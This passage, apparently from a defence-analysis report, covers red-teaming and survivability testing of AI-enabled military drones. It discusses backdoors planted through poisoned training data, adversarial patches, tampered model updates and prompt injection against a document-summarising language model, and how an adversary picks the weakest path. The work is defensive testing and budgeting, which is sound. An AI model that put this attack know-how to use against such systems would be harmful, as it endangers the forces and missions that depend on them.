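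Testing backdoors requires several trained models as well as several missions. According to the Department of Defense's AI test manual, training involves chance, so the same pictures can produce different models. A hundred missions with one poisoned model show how reliably that model responds to the trigger, but they count as only one trial of whether poisoning creates a backdoor. Testers can train ten poisoned copies of a small vehicle detector, but probably not of a large language model.

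Testers can place attacks inside a model only if its developer gives them the necessary access. Under the AI manual, the programme manager is responsible for giving test organisations access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and should seek access to the trained weights through the contract. If the contract omits this clause, testers may only be able to attack the model from outside.

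The second test bypasses every defence that keeps attacks out. For example, loading altered weights directly onto a test drone does not test the signature check. The second test may therefore produce a high P(K|H) for an attack that almost never gets in.

### Why an end-to-end test is not enough

In an end-to-end test, the red team starts outside the system, and testers follow each attack through to the end of the mission. This estimates P(K) directly, but if the testers record only lost missions, they cannot tell whether susceptibility or vulnerability was the problem. Eighteen losses in 100 missions could come from a drone with a P(H) of 0.9 and a P(K|H) of 0.2, which attacks nearly always reach but seldom defeat, or from one with the two values swapped.

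Logging every hit solves this problem but may leave very few hits to study. Suppose the red team gets through on 2 of 20 missions and the drone completes both. A summary could truthfully report 20 missions under attack and no kills, but only the two hits provide evidence about P(K|H), and they are consistent with any value up to 78 percent.

A programme could complete both kinds of test in the manual and still not have separate estimates of P(H) and P(K|H). The manual distinguishes cooperative tests, in which testers attack openly, from adversarial tests, in which an emulated enemy attacks while a unit carries out its mission. Cooperative tests include both penetration tests, which are largely about getting in, and controlled damage tests, which are about what happens afterwards. Adversarial tests usually cover the whole attack, from entry to effect.

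End-to-end tests are still necessary because they include combinations that the separate tests leave out. For example, an enemy might jam the video link as the drone passes over a patch, so that the operator cannot check the model's label. DoD's general test instruction requires testers to evaluate coordinated attacks where they apply. A clumsy intrusion attempt might also make the crew suspicious enough to turn back, in which case the mission fails even though the attack never scored a hit.

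A small end-to-end test can check the combined result of the two separate tests. If they give a P(K) of 0.18, the drone should lose three or four of 20 missions. It would have only about a 2 percent chance of losing none, and about the same chance of losing eight or more. Either result would suggest that the separate tests had missed something.

### What 30 missions without a kill can show

Suppose the testers hit the drone on 30 independent missions and lose none of them. If the true P(K|H) is p, the probability of this result is:

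(1 − p)³⁰

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.095. The testers can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence only that P(K|H) is below about 10 percent. When there are no kills, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper bound. The table gives exact bounds.

| Hits in the test | Kills | 95% upper bound on P(K\|H) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
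| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Thirty hits are too few to settle many practical disputes. In an earlier example, the developer's contract capped P(K|H) at 0.2, and retraining lowered the true value from 0.3 to 0.15. In 30 hits, the original drone would lose about nine missions. That result is consistent with values from about 0.15 to 0.49, so the army could not prove that the drone broke the contract. The developer would need roughly 370 hits to have an 80 percent chance of proving that the retrained drone met the cap.

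Separate tests make better use of a small number of trials. Suppose the red team makes 30 attempts without a hit, and the drone then takes 30 placed hits without a kill. With at least 90 percent confidence, the probability of a hit and the probability that a hit kills the drone are both below 9.5 percent, so the probability of a kill per attempt is below 0.9 percent. An end-to-end test would need about 250 missions without a kill to show this with the same confidence. This advantage depends on the placed hits being realistic, which is hard to ensure when the red team has not produced any.

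These figures assume that the trials are independent, and field trials often are not. Thirty flights over one patch on one sunny afternoon are mostly repetitions of the same trial. If the testers use six patch designs and fly over each five times, and each design either works or fails every time, they have only six independent trials. With no kills, the upper bound is then 39 percent instead of 10. It is better to test 30 different patches once each than one patch 30 times.

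DoD encourages testers to make up for small samples by combining results from different stages of development, using Bayesian or similar statistical methods. If an earlier test produced 60 hits without a kill, adding the new 30 lowers the bound to about 3 percent. But if the developers retrained the model between the tests, the first 60 hits were on a different model. The instruction requires testers to review whether later hardware or software changes have affected data they have already accepted. If a model changes every month, testers may have to discard most of the old data after this review.

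Simulation can supply thousands of trials, but its results are only as good as the simulated patches, weather and operators. Three thousand simulated hits without a kill put the upper bound on P(K|H) at 0.1 percent, but only for the simulated drone. The FAIREST project's simulated minefield crossing resembles the second test design, because the researchers imposed poor visibility on the system and studied how it performed. However, poor visibility is not an attack, and the exercise could not measure how often an enemy would cause it. A version with attacks would estimate P(K|H), and testers would then need to check that estimate against some real missions.

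### An enemy that practises

The 10 percent bound assumes that the enemy's attacks will resemble the 30 in the test. An enemy with a stolen copy of the model can pick the attacks that work best.

Suppose 5 percent of patch designs defeat the drone every time and the rest never do. A tester who tries 30 designs at random has a 21 percent chance of seeing no kills. The enemy can try 100 designs in private and has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that works. It then prints that design for every truck, which brings P(K|H) close to 1.

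More random trials don't solve this. If only one design in 1,000 works, a tester who tries 299 has a 74 percent chance of seeing no kills and reporting an upper bound of 1 percent on the share that work. An enemy that tries 5,000 designs would still have a 99 percent chance of finding one that works. The enemy can test designs on a computer at almost no cost, while the army's trials require a drone and an operator.

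The red team should therefore practise too. As in adaptive tests of model defences, it should know how the defence works and have a copy of the model. It can try as many attacks as it likes before the test, then use only the best one on the scored missions. Thirty missions without a kill then support a much stronger claim, that this team's best attack defeats the drone less than 10 percent of the time. Another team, or the same team with six more months, may still find a better attack. A test result therefore needs a date and a description of what the red team knew, and it loses value as the enemy learns.

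The enemy can also learn during a war. If it sees strikes on trucks with one pattern and none on trucks with another, it knows to keep the second. Testers can imitate this by telling the red team the result of each mission and letting it change its attack. The missions are then no longer independent, so the simple formula does not apply. But the trend in losses may be more useful to a commander than a bound.

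### What American law and policy require

American law has distinguished susceptibility from vulnerability since the 1980s. The live-fire statute in Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code dates from October 1986. In December 1987 Congress amended its definition of survivability testing, replacing a reference to operational requirements with "susceptibility to attack". Testers must now put "primary emphasis" on vulnerability that could cause casualties and give "equal consideration" to susceptibility and combat performance. It is hard to follow both phrases literally, but casualties clearly come first.

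The statute does not require tests of unmanned systems, though the Secretary of Defense can designate one for testing. It defines the test as firing munitions at the system, so an attack with a printed patch would not count. A covered system cannot go beyond low-rate production until testing is complete, and a significant upgrade can require a new test. This schedule suits an aircraft better than a model that may change several times after the last drone is delivered.

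Section 223 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022 covers more kinds of threat. Its text in the U.S. Code refers to digital technology for "full spectrum survivability and lethality testing" against kinetic and non-kinetic threats. The section gave the Pentagon's test director until April 14, 2023 to tell Congress what changes to existing law this might require.

DoD's December 2024 instruction puts this into policy. It defines survivability as the degree to which a system and its users "can survive and resume the mission" after an attack, including "susceptibility to attack, vulnerability if hit, recoverability from the attack" and user casualties. The instruction applies live-fire testing to critical systems that can "degrade, disable, deceive, or destroy forces or missions", a broader category than the statute covers. It is arguable whether a drone that only reports what its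 sensors detect meets this description.

The instruction's glossary is less useful for multiplying probabilities. It defines susceptibility as the *ability* to avoid "being seen or engaged", so high susceptibility would, read literally, be desirable. It defines vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit, which can be found and fixed but has no probability attached.

"Engaged" also sets the boundary earlier than a hit, since an aircraft can come under fire without being hit. Suppose the enemy engages the drone on 80 percent of missions, three quarters of these engagements produce a hit, and P(K|H) is 0.3. P(K) is then 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.18. An analyst who multiplies the probability of engagement by P(K|H) gets 0.24, which is too high because it counts missed attacks as hits.

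The survivability manual puts susceptibility and vulnerability under separate headings in test plans and reports. For missiles and other kinetic threats, testers must report the probability of a hit, the likely hit locations and the uncertainty. For cyber attacks, the Department of Defense instead asks for lists of the actions the system prevented and those it did not.

Such a list cannot replace P(H). If the system prevents 11 of the red team's 12 actions but the twelfth works every time, an enemy that finds the twelfth will get in whenever it wants, even though the list shows a failure rate of only 8 percent. A printed patch is even harder to report because it does not fit neatly into any of the manual's named categories: kinetic, cyber, electromagnetic, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The manual also mentions "AI-based threats", but this seems to mean threats that use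 AI, not threats to AI such as a patch.

The AI manual applies the split between susceptibility and vulnerability by requiring survivability testing of AI-enabled systems to follow both the general instruction and the survivability manual. Testers must consider the larger attack surface that a model's data, weights and sensors create. But the AI manual does not define a hit on a model, so two programmes could follow it and produce susceptibility estimates that cannot be compared. The AI manual does not cover the ground station's language model, but the general rules still apply to the system as a whole.

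The manual deals with changing models better than the statute does. Test plans must state when and how often developers train the models, including during the test, and testers must track versions of the data and the model. They must also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. For P(K|H), it would be sensible to extend this rule and withhold some of the attacks as well. Otherwise the developers can train the model on the exact patches used in the test, and it may pass without getting any better at resisting others.

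No programme can run hundreds of trials of every attack, so the rules require a mission-based risk assessment to choose what to test. Testers identify the functions the mission depends on and the threats that could affect them, and they update the assessment as the system and the threats change. For the drone, they would probably prioritise vehicle detection over the software that formats the reports.

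Pressure to field systems quickly may reduce the number of trials further. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* describes a "new sense of urgency" in operational testing, which it attributes to the Secretary's acquisition reforms and the pace of technology and threats. The 2024 instruction already allows urgent-need programmes, which must field a system in under two years, to postpone some live-fire testing until after deployment. If a programme saves time by testing 30 hits instead of 100, and none of them kills the system, the upper bound on P(K|H) is 10 percent instead of 3. Commanders should know about this higher bound when they receive the system.

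### DARPA's SABER exercises

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) described to prospective contractors how DARPA's SABER programme would build and use its red team. Bastian, by then the programme's manager, argued that the Pentagon had no suitable test grounds, tools or procedures for red-teaming AI in realistic conditions, and no guidelines for certifying red teams.

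The planned team combines physical attacks, attacks on models, cyber attacks and electronic warfare, and can strike anywhere from the sensors to the training data. It counts only attacks that affect the AI, which is close to the rule that a hit must involve what the model processes.

Bastian planned two exercises of nine months each, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle drives cross-country to a goal while the red team interferes with its perception, and the main measure is the vehicle's average speed. In the second, a rotary-wing drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions, and the main measure is how often it completes them. Bastian chose systems that differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement, hoping that attacks developed on both will also work on new systems. Two systems are a small sample for this purpose, and neither exercise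 tests a language model.

SABER's core measure is the effectiveness of the red team, R:

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a normalised scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. If the weights are equal, the vehicle's speed falls from 10 to 6 km/h, and T and C are both 0.5, then P is 0.6 and R is about 1.9. Bastian's goal is to raise R 40 percent above its starting value by the fourth experiment.

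R is useful for judging whether the red team is improving, but it cannot replace P(H) and P(K|H). If the team halves the cost of its attack, R rises from 1.9 to 2.2, although the vehicle is no easier to stop. With equal weights, an instant, free attack that has no effect scores 3, while a slow, expensive attack that stops the vehicle completely scores 1.5. Different weights can reverse this order. Bastian also calls 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging, so a low value would have to mean a high risk.

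The exercises could still produce much of the data needed to measure susceptibility and vulnerability separately. The teams that supply the vehicle and the drone also give the red team access to them, so testers will probably learn more about vulnerability than about how a real enemy would get in. If the testers log whether each attack reached the model's input, they can work out how often the system failed when one did. An enemy is less likely to have an attack ready if it takes six months to prepare, so the time and cost figures bear on susceptibility, but only if SABER reports them separately from the damage.

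## Dividing a defence budget between avoiding and withstanding

On a single attack path, halving P(H) reduces the expected losses as much as halving P(K|H). For the reconnaissance drone, either better route planning that halved P(H) or a better model that halved P(K|H) would cut the losses to patches from 18 missions in 100 to 9. The choice therefore depends on what each option costs, how much it reduces performance, how far the army trusts the estimates, and how many attack paths it covers.

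Route planning needs no new equipment, but a drone that avoids roads where adversarial patches are likely will find fewer enemy vehicles, because those vehicles use roads. Retraining the drone's model to withstand patches takes computing time and may lower its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Testers can measure the effect of retraining in a few weeks, whereas the effect of route planning depends on where the enemy lays its patches next. Retraining also helps wherever the drone flies, not just in the area a route plan covers.

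Designers should compare proportional cuts, because percentage points can mislead. Suppose poisoned training data has a P(H) of 0.05 and a P(K|H) of 0.8, for a P(K) of 4 percent. Lowering P(K|H) by 20 points, to 0.6, reduces P(K) to 3 percent. Lowering P(H) by only 4 points, to 0.01, reduces P(K) to 0.8 percent.

A measure also prevents fewer losses when another measure already protects against the same path. If P(H) is 0.6, a second type of sensor that lowers P(K|H) for patches from 0.3 to 0.1 prevents 12 losses in 100 missions. If route planning has already halved P(H), the same sensor prevents only 6.

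### Three paths at once

A real system has several attack paths, and few measures help with all of them. In this invented example, the drone faces three. For each path, P(H) is the probability that an attack gets through if the enemy tries it.

| Path | P(H) | P(K\|H) | P(K) | Measure on offer | P(K) with the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 | Data provenance lowers P(H) to 0.01 | 0.008 |
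| Physical patch | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | A second sensor type lowers P(K\|H) to 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Tampered update | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Signed updates lower P(H) to 0.02 | 0.018 |

If the enemy tries all three and the results are independent, the drone has to survive each one:

P(S) = (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.716

Data provenance raises survival to 0.740, signed updates to 0.773, and the second sensor to 0.821. Signed updates and the second sensor together raise it to 0.886, a gain of 17.0 percentage points. This is slightly more than the 16.2-point sum of their separate gains, because surviving one attack helps a drone only if it also survives the others.

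The second sensor is the best single purchase, although it leaves P(H) for patches at 0.6. An army that judged its defences by how many attacks they kept out would give the sensor no credit and would rank data provenance and signed updates about equally, since each cuts P(H) to a fifth. But signed updates add more than twice as much survival as data provenance, because tampering was the more dangerous path to begin with.

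Assuming that attacks are independent is convenient but not always correct. An enemy could plant a backdoor with poisoned photographs and trigger it with a printed patch, so that the two attacks work only together. An operator who has caught one attack may also check everything else more carefully.

### An enemy that picks the best path

An enemy may attack along only one path, because it lacks the money or skilled people for more or because it fears that a clumsy attempt on one would put the defenders on guard against the others. If it knows the drone well, it will choose the path with the highest P(K), so the drone's chance of being killed is the largest of the three figures, 0.18.

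| Measures bought | Survival if the enemy tries every path | P(K) if it uses only the best path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.716 | 0.18 (patch) |
| Data provenance | 0.740 | 0.18 (patch) |
| Signed updates | 0.773 | 0.18 (patch) |
| Data provenance and signed updates | 0.799 | 0.18 (patch) |
| Second sensor | 0.821 | 0.09 (update) |
| Signed updates and second sensor | 0.886 | 0.06 (patch) |
| All three | 0.916 | 0.06 (patch) |

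Signed updates alone do nothing against this enemy, because it would use a patch anyway. Adding the second sensor halves P(K) to 0.09, and the enemy switches to tampering with updates. Signed updates then lower P(K) to 0.06, and the patch is again the enemy's best choice. Data provenance never helps in this example, because poisoning the data is never the enemy's best choice.

The army should therefore spend on the worst path first, and only until another path becomes equally bad. A cheaper sensor that lowered P(K|H) for patches to 0.15 would bring that path's P(K) to 0.09, the same as for updates. Without signed updates, the cheaper sensor would protect the drone from this enemy as well as the better one would. The better sensor is therefore worth its extra price only if the army also signs its updates.

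An enemy that doesn't know about the second sensor will keep using patches (P(K) of 0.06) instead of switching to updates (P(K) of 0.09). So hiding the sensor saves three missions in 100, at least until the enemy works out why its patches have stopped working.

In this calculation, P(H) for each path must be conditional on the enemy trying that path. Suppose the 0.1 for updates meant instead that the enemy tampers with updates before one mission in five and succeeds half the time. If the enemy then concentrated on updates, P(H) would be 0.5 and P(K) would be 0.45, making updates by far the worst path. Records of past attacks can easily hide this, because they mostly reflect the enemy's preferences before the defences changed.

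Most enemies probably fall between the two cases. A large state can try everything, while a militia may have only patches. Against the militia, the second sensor is the only measure of the three worth buying. In this example, the sensor is the best single measure against all these enemies, so the army can choose it without first determining which one it will face.

### Prices, side effects and uncertain estimates

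Bryant proposes comparing defences either by how much each one cuts the expected mission loss relative to its cost, or by how much the army can cut that loss within a fixed budget. The two methods can favour different defences. Suppose signed updates cost $1 million for the whole fleet, data provenance costs $2 million and the second sensor costs $5 million. Signed updates are the best value, at 5.7 points of survival per million dollars, compared with 2.1 for the sensor and 1.2 for provenance.

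With a budget of $5 million, an army that bought the best value first would sign its updates and then spend $2 million on provenance, because it could no longer afford the sensor. Survival would be 0.799, compared with 0.821 if it had bought only the sensor. The difference is larger against an enemy that picks the best path. Signatures and provenance would leave P(K) at 0.18, while the sensor alone would halve it. Another $1 million would buy both the sensor and the signatures, so the programme manager has a good argument for requesting it.

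Side effects can change which defence is better. A heat camera adds weight, which shortens flights. If the shorter flights cause the drone to fail about 6 more missions in 100 for ordinary reasons, such as not reaching the far end of the search area, the camera is no longer better than signed updates against an enemy that tries everything. Signing has almost no effect on flight, but somebody has to guard the key and replace it if it leaks.

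Errors in the estimates can also change which defence gives better survival. If the second sensor lowers P(K|H) for patches only to 0.2, survival is 0.769, just below the 0.773 from signed updates. Defences have often turned out weaker than they appeared in their developers' tests, so the programme should have a red team check the sensor's P(K|H) before it orders several hundred cameras.

The army doesn't need an exact value for every input. Bryant suggests using sensitivity analysis, which varies each input to see how much the answer changes, to find where better information would help most. In this example, if the enemy tries every path, the sensor beats signed updates whenever P(H) for patches is above about 0.35. If the true value is near 0.6, an exercise with 30 flights would probably be enough to show that it is above 0.35. Further flights to distinguish 0.55 from 0.65 would not change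 the decision.

P(K) also gives every kill equal weight, though commanders do not. Bryant's simulation of armed drones measures the damage from a cyber attack by both the extra drones lost and the targets not struck, and lets the user weight the two in any way. The weights can determine which defence to buy. If tampered updates made the reconnaissance drone crash, and the army counted a crash as three failed missions, signed updates would save the equivalent of about 22 missions in 100 on their path, while the second sensor would save 12 on its path.

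The choice also depends on whether losses arrive together. Across 100 drones flying one mission each, adversarial patches cause 18 kills on average and tampered updates cause 9. But one tampered update can reach the whole fleet, so the average of 9 reflects a 10 percent chance of losing about 90 drones or their missions. Signing updates reduces that chance to 2 percent. A commander who could absorb 18 losses but not 90 might reasonably buy signed updates before the sensor, even though the sensor prevents more kills on average.

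### When to keep attacks out and when to withstand them

Keeping attacks out deserves priority where the army controls the route an attack would take and a successful attack would nearly always make the mission fail. Updates are the clearest case, because the army decides who may change the model's weights, and a model whose weights an attacker has changed may fail in ways that are hard to notice. Most methods of withstanding an attack depend on noticing it, because they switch control to a fallback or an operator once the attack is detected.

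Returns diminish even here. Signing lowers P(H) for updates from 0.1 to 0.02, which prevents about 7 kills in 100 missions. Halving P(H) again, perhaps by keeping the key in a guarded building, would prevent fewer than one more, so the money would do more good on another path.

Withstanding attacks deserves priority over avoiding them where the enemy controls the system's inputs, as with the drone's camera and captured documents. For the camera, the money can go to a second sensor, a better model, or more time for the operator to check.

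When a language model summarises captured documents, planners should assume that a prompt injection will nearly always work. They should therefore spend on limiting what the model may do and on operators who have time to check its summaries, rather than on the model itself. If operators don't have time, the army should keep captured documents away from the model and accept slower summaries.

Unknown attack paths are also a reason to spend on withstanding attacks, because defenders cannot close a path they have not found. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* argues similarly that an adversary can look for the conditions testers did not cover, so a safety case built on best-case conditions will fail once an adversary is present. It recommends a fallback that hands control back to the operator as soon as the connection or the model's confidence returns.

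A hypothetical fourth path with a P(H) of 0.3 and a P(K|H) of 0.5 would have a P(K) of 0.15. An army that had bought signed updates and the second sensor but did not know about this path would believe that its worst path had a P(K) of 0.06. Against an enemy that had found the fourth path, the two purchases would have lowered P(K) only from 0.18 to 0.15.

A fallback that doesn't depend on the kind of attack would also help on the fourth path. Suppose a motion detector and a better-trained operator together lower P(K|H) by a quarter on every path. Although this is a weak defence on each path, it raises survival from 0.716 to 0.782 counting only the three known paths, slightly more than signed updates do. For the army that has already bought signed updates and the sensor, the unknown path is the enemy's best option, and the fallback lowers P(K) there from 0.15 to about 0.11.

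A fallback that starts only when the model's confidence is low will not start if an unknown attack leaves the model confidently wrong. The motion detector would be a better safeguard if it ran all the time and showed its results next to the model's, because nobody would have to recognise the attack first.

An army that buys extra drones to absorb losses should not count them as protection for the AI model they share. The Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) rejects relying on numbers against cyber attacks, because one exploitable weakness can defeat every system with the same configuration and connections. A second drone with the same model would be equally exposed to a tampered update. It would still help against ordinary breakdowns, and against an adversarial patch if it saw the patch from a different angle.

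### Compliance checklists

A compliance checklist lists the controls a system should have, and assessors count how many are in place. This requires no guesses about probability and works well for measures that almost every system needs, such as signed updates. But the count gives a control on a minor attack path the same weight as one on the worst path.

Pitcher and Andress (2021), in *Cyber Survivability for Future and Legacy DoD Weapon Systems*, ask whether a system that complies with 90 percent of its controls is more survivable than one that complies with 70 percent. They answer that it depends on which controls deal with the greatest risks. The three-path example supports them. A drone with data provenance and signed updates has two of the three measures and survives with probability 0.799, while a drone with only the second sensor survives with probability 0.821. If the enemy picks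 the best path, the drone with the higher compliance score is twice as likely to be killed.

The checklist for American defence systems is also long. Pitcher and Andress, who worked on cyber survivability at the Joint Staff, describe a catalogue of about 800 technical controls. Experts judged that 239 might apply to weapon systems. They rated 98 as highly applicable and 86 as somewhat applicable, and said the other 55 needed interpretation.

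The Joint Staff became dissatisfied with this approach in 2015, when the Pentagon's test director reported that testers kept finding the same high-risk weaknesses in almost every system. Pitcher and Andress call these weaknesses the "dirty dozen". The only cyber requirement for the older systems was to do enough to obtain an authorization to operate, which is an official's formal acceptance of the remaining risk. The Joint Staff concluded that compliance was necessary but not sufficient.

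This history is weaker evidence against checklists than it first appears. Programmes should have fixed these weaknesses before operational testing, so a properly enforced checklist might have caught many of them. However, a designer still could not have used it to decide whether to buy the heat camera.

### The Cyber Survivability Endorsement

In 2015 the Deputy Secretary of Defense asked for a separate mandatory requirement for cybersecurity. The Joint Staff instead added an endorsement to the existing survivability requirement, so that programme managers would weigh cyber protection against cost, schedule and other kinds of performance. Between January 2017 and July 2022, the Joint Staff reviewed more than 340 requirements documents covering over 200 systems.

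A sponsor (the organisation that asks for the new system) first works out a risk category in five steps:

1. Choose the type of mission. Nuclear deterrence and other strategic missions are at the top.
2. Choose the level of adversary that the system will probably face.
3. Decide how much the system's critical functions depend on computing.
4. Judge how badly the loss or compromise of the system would affect the mission.
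5. Combine these four answers into a risk category.

The sponsor then considers ten "cyber survivability attributes" and selects those most critical to the system, using the category as a guide to how many to choose. The Joint Staff warns that choosing too many, or failing to adapt them to the system, can add unnecessary cost.

According to Pitcher and Andress, the first six attributes are for preventing a cyber event, the next two are for mitigating it so the system can finish its current mission, the ninth is for recovering to "fight another day", and the tenth is for adapting as the threat changes. Prevention corresponds to P(H) and mitigation to P(K|H), while recovery and adaptation mostly benefit later missions.

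Six of the ten attributes concern prevention and two concern withstanding an attack. These counts are not a recommended budget, but a sponsor who divided the money equally among the ten would spend 60 percent of it on prevention. On the drone, this would pay for provenance, signatures and authenticated links many times over and leave little for the second sensor.

The tenth attribute, managing the system's configuration throughout its life, is the most useful one against an enemy that chooses its path. The Joint Staff calls it the most critical of the ten. It says the usual one to three years for designing, funding and fielding a fix may be acceptable against a new missile but is too slow for a new cyber threat. In the three-path example, the worst path changes from patches to updates and back as the army buys its defences, so a programme that spends its whole budget before the first flight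 cannot respond to those changes.

The Joint Staff also argues that considering survivability early can lower a system's total cost, because adding protection to a finished design often means re-engineering it. Developers can add signature checks for updates to the drone's software fairly late, but a heat camera needs space, power and a mounting. The designers therefore have to decide on this second sensor before they decide on signed updates, even if the army ends up paying for the updates first.

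AI enters the process mainly at the third step. Sponsors usually can't judge how much a system depends on computing until they have compared possible designs, but the Joint Staff notes that a requirement for AI, machine learning or autonomous control can make this clear earlier. This is sensible but limited, because knowing that the reconnaissance drone depends on its model doesn't show which attack path to the model is worst. The process is also built around cyber events, and a printed patch on a truck roof fits that category poorly, if at all.

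The endorsement doesn't put a number on the benefit of each attribute either. The Joint Staff names nine existing guides and assessment methods and says they are not yet enough to give the department a measurable rating of a system's cyber risk. It left that work to the next version of its guide. For now, a programme could use the endorsement to decide which functions and enemies matter, and use P(H) and P(K|H) to compare the measures it can afford.

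Small drones may not go through the process. The endorsement is mandatory only for programmes in the Pentagon's joint requirements system, and armies tend to buy small drones quickly and outside such systems. The Joint Staff does encourage other programmes to use it.

### Risk-management guidance for AI

DoD (2025) is the US defence department's separate guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of AI. It matches threats to controls for each phase of a system's life, from design and development through deployment to monitoring. It applies to any AI system that the department operates, or that a contractor operates for it, but not retroactively to systems already in service.

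Under the guide, the people responsible for each system decide which AI-specific controls are "appropriate and feasible", and they record any departure from the standard set in the system's security plan. If they cannot fix a serious finding before deployment, the authorizing official can refuse permission to operate or grant it with a written justification and a plan for the remaining risk.

This is more flexible than a checklist, and it makes someone accountable for the remaining risk. But feasibility is a poor way to set priorities. All three measures in the example are feasible, and the easiest, signing, gives no protection by itself against an enemy that plans to use a patch.

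The guide's procedures may also shift spending towards software. After each round of tests, scans of the computers and applications around the model produce a list of findings, and administrators must address those rated high or critical. These scans would not reveal that an adversarial patch can hide a truck from the model, but DoD also calls for testing AI in a realistic contested environment, which could. It also mentions containers as one way to package a model and notes that they let a team roll back to an earlier version, which would help the system withstand an attack.

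In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) start from the threats instead. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and draw on its public catalogue of attacks on AI. They divide a system into four elements: the environment (networks, computing and storage), the AI platform (the software around the model), the model, and the data. For each threat, they recommend controls in the affected elements and discuss the remaining risk.

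This would help a designer notice that signed updates don't protect against a patch. But Kressel and colleagues require only that each risk be addressed in at least one element, and a risk can be addressed without being reduced much. Training the model on a few patches addresses the patch threat, but P(K) for patches may still be 0.15. The four elements also have no obvious place for a heat camera or an operator who checks the video, and these may be the drone's best defences against patches.

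Divided responsibilities can lead to the same gap. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of them from the Pentagon's AI office, describe an example in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). A penetration-testing team looks for familiar software flaws but never tries an altered input, and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without asking what an adversarial patch would make it do. Both groups approve the system, and neither has a reason to spend money on defending it against the patch.

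They propose that developers make a single argument, supported by evidence, that the system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk. They define risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. That definition is broad enough to include expected mission loss, but it combines P(H) and P(K|H) into one probability. A programme could easily separate them by making two claims for each attack path, one about how often attacks get through and one about what happens when they do. The safety board and the penetration testers would then supply evidence for the same argument, and a missing claim would be easier to spot.

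Official guidance in this area is still changing. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the defence department had begun to call itself, announced a five-phase approach to cybersecurity risk. It promised an environment that is hardened, verifiable, continuously monitored and actively defended. Hardening and active defence mostly concern keeping attackers out, while monitoring helps with both avoiding and withstanding attacks.

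There appears to be no published study of whether engineers make better design decisions when they separate susceptibility from vulnerability. The Joint Staff says that the armed services have benefited from considering cyber survivability in all kinds of programme, but it gives no figures, and its process differs from separating susceptibility and vulnerability. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of engineers the same drone and budget, having only one group work with P(H) and P(K|H), and then having the same red team attack both designs.
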